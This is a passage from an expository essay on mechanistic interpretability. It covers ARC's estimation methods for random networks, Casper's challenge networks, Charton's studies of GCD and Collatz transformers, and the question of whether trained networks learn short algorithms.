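ARC has turned to untrained networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), which launched a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes, acknowledges that good estimates for trained networks are hard to produce "even for tiny models". ARC plans to find methods that work on random weights, where every training run begins, and then adjust those methods after each step of training.

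The first half of this plan has gone well. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes a method for estimating the average output of a network with several plain layers and random weights. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the averages, variances and some higher-order statistics of each layer from those of the layer before, without running the network. For a network with n neurons per layer, it needs about 1/n as much computing as sampling to reach the same error, as long as n is large enough for the number of layers. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) reports methods that compete with sampling on other random problems, such as estimating the share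 of solutions to a random logic puzzle.

The networks in AlgZoo are difficult for two further reasons. First, training can make particular higher-order statistics important, and a method designed for random weights would ignore them. Second, recurrent networks use the same weights at every step. ARC expects this to create structure even when the weights are random, so it considers random recurrent networks much harder than random layered ones. Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type", meaning one with structure that the method has to identify. Presumably the ten-weight network is too simple to count. Winer adds that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

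A December 2026 result limits what these methods can achieve. ARC had hoped that mechanistic estimates could always do slightly better than sampling, not just match it. The squared error of sampling shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so its cumulative error is infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic method would always keep this total finite. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports several problems where this is possible, but also a counterexample to the general conjecture, which an internal OpenAI model found and proved. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which claims only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling.

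### Estimates and understanding

ARC arguably asks for more than most people mean by understanding. A mechanic can know how an engine works without being able to calculate its fuel consumption from the shape of its parts. Someone who wants to know which algorithm the network uses learns a lot from the running maximum and the leave-one-out maxima, and may treat the small deviations behind its 4.7% error rate as noise. If ARC's standard were the only one, the explanations of modular addition would not count as explanations unless they predicted each network's error rate.

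ARC replies that explanations leave out the important part if they treat rare failures as noise, because ARC's goal is to find out how often an AI system would do something catastrophic. Such failures may be far too rare to appear in any sample. *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate the chance of all three together. Someone who knows that the events are independent can estimate each separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

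In another respect, the standard may be too weak. ARC does not expect people to understand the explanations that its methods would use. It writes that an explanation could be as large as the network and "as incomprehensible to a human". An algorithm would read the explanation and calculate the estimate. Such an explanation could pass both of ARC's tests even if nobody could learn from it how the network finds the second-largest number.

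An estimate can also have a low squared error without explaining anything about the network. When readers asked for a contest with trained networks, Hilton answered that contestants could use a lot of compute to fit a predictor to many such networks, and that this would be much harder for mechanistic methods to beat. Such a predictor would estimate accuracy well. Only the requirement that estimates be mechanistic rules it out, and ARC cannot yet define that requirement.

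ARC has described this work's relation to interpretability in different ways. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) compares its reasoning about a network's mechanisms to mechanistic interpretability. FAR.AI's summary of Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* presents the matching sampling principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. But in the post on AlgZoo, ARC describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

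The last description is probably the most accurate, although the two aims may converge again. Hilton suspects researchers could extract useful insights from an algorithm that estimated a network's behaviour very accurately for the computation it used, but says it is not yet clear how well this would work.

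## What if the network has learned no short algorithm?

When researchers fail to find an algorithm in a trained network, the network may be using one they do not recognise, or there may be none to find. Every network is trivially a program, because its weights and formula produce its answers. "No short algorithm" means that no description of the computation is much shorter than the weights or a table of the answers.

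This can happen. There are 2¹²⁷⁶⁹ ways to label the 12,769 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112 with a 0 or a 1, but fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs of up to 1,000 bits, so almost none of the labellings can be produced by a program that short. A network trained on a typical labelling could only store the answers. Researchers usually choose tasks that have short rules, but a network can store the answers for those too, or learn a rule that covers only part of the task.

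### A rule that the network did not learn

Researchers who choose their own tasks can avoid the ones they cannot explain. Stephen Casper tried to prevent this in February 2023 by publishing two trained networks and asking others to find the secret rule behind each one's training labels. He reports on the attempt in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023).

One network sorted pictures of handwritten digits into two classes. In *Solving the mechanistic interpretability challenges EIS VII*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) found 48 neurons that responded to pictures resembling a particular handwritten 1, an image provided as a hint with the challenge, and 31 that responded to pictures resembling its negative. If either set of neurons was active enough, the network output the label 1. The rule Heimersheim and Hobbhahn inferred agreed with the network on 96.2% of pictures,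 and Casper confirmed that it was correct.

The other network was a one-layer transformer that received two numbers, x and y, from 0 to 112. Its labels came from this procedure:

1. Start with z = 0.
2. If x² < 200√y, add 3.
3. If y² < 600√x, subtract 2.
4. Round x^1.5 down, take the remainder after dividing by 8, subtract 5, and add the result to z.
5. If y < 133 − x and z < −3, add 5.5.
6. The label is 0 if z is negative and 1 otherwise.

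For x = 30 and y = 21, step 2 adds 3 and step 3 subtracts 2. Step 4 subtracts 1, because 30^1.5 rounds down to 164, which leaves 4. The total is 0, so the label is 1. With y = 20, step 2 does not apply, the total is −3, and the label is 0. Because step 4 depends only on x, the labels form irregular stripes in a plot with one row for each x, and curves cut across the stripes.

The network trained on half the pairs and got 98.6% of all pairs right. The same two researchers found that its attention hardly mattered. With every attention share fixed at its average, the network gave the same answer as before on 92.9% of pairs. In this simplified version, each input number adds a stored amount to two totals, and the answer is 1 if both totals are large enough:

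f(x) + g(y) > s and F(x) + G(y) > t

This formula matched the simplified network on 97.9% of pairs and the original on 91.5%. But f, g, F and G are lists with a separate entry for every possible input, about 450 numbers in all, and no equation generates them. The two researchers thought the network had memorized the shapes in the plot. They argued that nobody could recover the labelling rule from the weights, because the network had never learned it.

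Casper accepted this as a solution "with an asterisk", since the challenge had asked for the rule. Casper thought the network labelled points by interpolating between nearby training examples. This counts against the hope that networks generally learn the program behind their data, and that people could learn about a subject by studying a network trained on it. Casper also expects little progress in thoroughly explaining networks on tasks that nobody chose for that purpose. One network is weak evidence for that, especially since the rule it was trained on was deliberately awkward. A network that stores answers for an arbitrary mixture of roots and remainders may still learn an algorithm for a more regular task.

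Later in 2023, another researcher did see a coherent algorithm in the same network. Adding up just four of its 1,024 neurons reproduced 98.7% of its answers. One neuron favoured the answer 1 throughout certain rows, one favoured 1 towards the right-hand end, and two favoured 0 towards the left or right. Combinations of these produce every pattern in the plot, such as the row for x = 30, which changes from 0 to 1 between y = 20 and y = 21. On this account, the network uses a sensible procedure to colour the rows and interpolates only to place the colour changes. The researcher was not certain of this explanation.

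Both accounts need stored information about each row, and neither contains x^1.5 or a remainder. They differ mainly over whether such a procedure counts as an algorithm.

Casper also pointed out that the network made its mistakes near the curves but learned the stripes well, and that the original solution did not explain why. Interpolation is a plausible explanation. About 56 training examples in each row help establish the colour of a stripe, but only the few nearest a curve help establish where the colour changes.

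### Algorithms that cover only some inputs

A network can also learn an orderly procedure that works for only some inputs. The greatest common divisor of two numbers is the largest number that divides both. The textbook method, Euclid's algorithm, finds it by repeated subtraction or division, as do the networks that Claude agents wrote. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained four-layer transformers to find it for pairs of numbers up to a million, written out as digits.

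With ordinary base-10 digits, the network was right on 84.7% of random pairs. It could nevertheless produce only 13 of the 100 divisors from 1 to 100. It scored well because small divisors are so common, with about 61% of random pairs having no common divisor above 1. Charton found that three rules describe almost everything the network did:

1. All pairs with the same greatest common divisor get the same answer.
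2. The answer is right if the divisor is 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 or 100.
3. For any other divisor, the answer is the largest number on that list that divides it.

The network correctly answers 4 for 8 and 12. For 7 and 14, it answers 1 instead of 7 because 1 is the only number on the list that divides 7. The other numbers on the list are products of 2s and 5s, the prime factors of 10. For most of them, a number's last two digits are enough to test whether they divide it. The greatest common divisor of a random pair is one of the 13 numbers on the list about 84% of the time, which accounts for the network's accuracy.

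Some networks added to their lists after long delays. One that used base 1,000 seemed to stop improving for about 100 rounds of training, then within five rounds its accuracy on pairs with the divisor 3 rose from 0.2% to 93%. Charton compares the process to a sieve, because each new prime splits the existing groups of pairs into multiples and non-multiples. This process is unrelated to Euclid's algorithm, so a researcher who searched for Euclid's steps would not have found them.

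The rules also depend on the training data. When Charton made all divisors from 1 to 100 equally common, the answers seemed chaotic. After 266 rounds of training, one network answered 1 for every pair whose divisor contained no factor of 2 or 5. Two rounds later it answered 73 for all of them, and its overall accuracy had fallen from 81% to 4%. But the network had only changed the answer it gave to each group. The groups had stayed much the same, so the structure was still visible in which pairs got the same answer.

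Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, found similar order in a harder task. The Collatz sequence halves every even number and turns every odd number n into (3n + 1)/2. A "long step" starts from an odd number, applies the odd rule until the result is even, and then halves until the result is odd again. From 7, the odd rule gives 11, 17 and 26, and one halving gives 13. If the odd rule runs k times and the halving j times, the answer is

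((3/2)ᵏ × (n + 1) − 1) / 2ʲ

A programmer would write two loops. Charton and Narayanan prove that the last binary digits of n determine how often each loop runs. One loop runs k times, where k is the number of ones at the end of n. They trained 56 transformers, one for each base from 2 to 57, on odd numbers up to a trillion. Accuracy ranged from 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32 to 25% in base 3, but in every base it rose through the same levels.

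| Newly learned combinations of k and j | Share of odd numbers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1, j = 1 | 25% | 25% |
| k = 2, j = 1 | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| k = 1, j = 2, and k = 3, j = 1 | 18.75% | 56.25% |
| k = 1, j = 3, and k = 2, j = 2, and k = 4, j = 1 | 15.6% | 71.9% |

The measured levels were 25%, 37%, 55% and 71%, with a further step at 81%. At each level, the network was almost always right on the combinations it had learned and almost always wrong on the rest.

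Most of the mistakes followed a rule as well. In odd bases, about 70% of wrong answers were exactly the right answer multiplied by a small power of two, such as 2, 4 or 8, because the network had halved too few times. From 13, the correct path is 20, 10, 5, but a network that has learned to halve only once would stop at 10. Across all the networks, over 90% of failures came from repeating the correct steps the wrong number of times.

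Charton and Narayanan conclude that the networks did not learn a general algorithm. Each network behaves as if it had a separate formula for every combination it has learned, rather than the two loops, and it uses one of these formulas when a number needs more repetitions. High accuracy can hide this. The base-24 network was never right when k was 11 or more, but only one odd number in 1,024 requires that many repetitions.

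The base-11 network takes one step that remains unfamiliar. It sorts numbers by their binary endings, although their base-11 digits do not directly show those endings. When Charton and Narayanan trained 108 networks only to convert numbers between bases, just eight reached 98% accuracy, and none of those eight started from an odd base. They call the odd-base networks' ability to sort by binary endings a mystery. Both studies examined inputs and outputs but not weights, so they describe very precisely what the networks compute but largely leave open how they compute it.

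### Approximations and hidden answers

Some networks learn a simpler method that is nearly as good as the exact one. In a hidden Markov model, a Markov chain moves between hidden states, and each state produces a visible symbol at random. The best way to predict the next symbol is to keep a running probability for each hidden state and update it after every symbol, which takes the entire history into account.

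In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a single model with three hidden states and three symbols. One layer with one attention head was enough. The head attended mostly to a few recent symbols, which suggested that it used a finite window instead of the whole history. The researchers therefore worked out the best predictor that uses only the last eight symbols, gives each a weight according to its position, and adds up the weights. That predictor has just 72 weights.

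To compare it with the network, they fitted a probe that read the last eight symbols from the activations after the attention step. They combined the probe with the theoretical weights to predict the network's own output weights, and the two were almost identical. The match improved as they lengthened the window, and levelled off at around six symbols. A window loses little because older symbols carry less and less information about the current hidden state. A fitted probe is weaker evidence than a causal intervention, but the output weights it was used to predict came from ordinary training.

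Someone looking only for the running probabilities could have concluded that this network had no algorithm. Larger models are harder to characterise. When Dai and colleagues compared 12 language models with several known methods on 75 hidden Markov models, no method matched the language models' predictions throughout.

A network can even contain the solution to a problem while getting nearly every answer wrong. Learning With Errors is a mathematical problem behind many encryption schemes meant to withstand quantum computers. The challenge is to work out a secret list, in this case mostly zeros with a few ones, from many random public lists of numbers, each with a total. To produce each total, the numbers in the positions where the secret has a one are added up, the sum is divided by a fixed number called the modulus, and a small random error is added to the remainder. For example, if the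 secret is 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, the public list is 4, 7, 2, 9, 5 and the modulus is 11, the sum is 7 + 5 = 12, the remainder is 1, and the published total might be 2.

*How do Small Transformer Models Learn Hard Math Tasks?* (Saxena and Lauter, 2026) examines transformers trained on such data. The networks' predictions were almost never exactly right, but the secret was present in the positional embedding, the table of weights that represents each position in the list. When Saxena and Lauter added a training penalty that pushed most entries of this table towards zero, they could read the secret directly from the weights. Low accuracy would therefore have been a poor reason to stop looking inside these networks. However, the researchers knew what kind of secret to look for, and they might not have been able to interpret the same pattern in a task without a known secret.

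### Equally good networks with different attention

A pattern that looks random in one part of a network is also poor evidence that the network has no algorithm. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied strings that nest several kinds of brackets, such as [()]. The textbook method keeps a stack, a list of the brackets still open, and always closes the latest one first. A transformer using this method could attend to the last unclosed bracket, and earlier researchers had reported such patterns.

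Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers that were at least 97% accurate, but the models' attention patterns varied widely and mostly did not resemble a stack. This is because a network can find the open brackets by cancelling the contributions of matched pairs, which have no effect on what may come next. In [(), the contributions of the round brackets cancel and leave only that of the square one, so the next closing bracket must be square.

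The researchers prove that perfect predictions at every length require this cancellation, if the first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth and every bracket contributes to the result. Without it, a matched pair would leave a contribution behind, and inserting that pair enough times would change the prediction. With a suitable final layer, cancellation is also sufficient. Attention is otherwise so unconstrained that it can be spread equally over every position.

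Trained networks came closer to this ideal when they generalised better, and a training penalty on imperfect cancellation improved their performance on longer strings. The varied patterns therefore shared a principle, but it concerned how contributions combine across the network, so plotting a single head's attention could not have revealed it. Wen and colleagues also prove that removing parts from a sufficiently large random transformer can produce a close approximation of any given transformer. Individual parts may therefore look random even if the whole network works in an orderly way.

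### Signs of a short algorithm

Correct answers on inputs much longer than those in training are probably the best sign that a network has learned an algorithm, because it cannot have stored answers for inputs of a kind it has never seen. Failure on longer inputs is harder to interpret, since the Collatz networks fail when a number needs many repetitions, yet a few formulas describe their behaviour. Decompilation still failed on some networks that did generalise to longer inputs, so success on them does not guarantee that anyone will find the program. For a task with a fixed number of inputs, such as the one with x and y, longer inputs may not exist.

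Agreement between networks trained from different random starts is another sign that they have learned a short algorithm. The Collatz networks learned the same groups of numbers in the same order in every base. But two networks that had only stored the same training answers would also agree on those answers, and might interpolate between them in similar ways. Disagreement also proves little, because the bracket networks had very different attention patterns but similar accuracy.

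Regular mistakes can reveal what the network does instead of the correct calculation. An answer that is exactly twice the right one suggests that the network skipped a halving step, while randomly scattered mistakes would better fit an incomplete set of memorized answers. But interpolation can also produce regular mistakes, such as those along the curves in Casper's plot, and this approach can't be used on a network that makes no mistakes.

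The most direct measure of whether a network has learned a short algorithm is the length of the shortest description researchers have found, provided they also count the cases it gets wrong. This length is only an upper bound, because a shorter description may exist. For multiplication modulo a prime, the best description shrank abruptly when researchers sorted the numbers by their discrete logarithms. The same could happen for ARC's 432-weight network.

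As a control, researchers could train the same kind of network on shuffled answers, which almost certainly follow no short rule. If the best description of the original network were no shorter than that of the control, this would be some evidence, but not proof, that the original also stores its answers, because a shorter description might exist in terms that nobody has tried. Computer scientists have proved that no general procedure can find the length of the shortest program for every output. With a fixed limit on running time, researchers could in principle test every program up to a given length, but there are about 2 × 10³⁰¹ programs of up to 1,000 bits.
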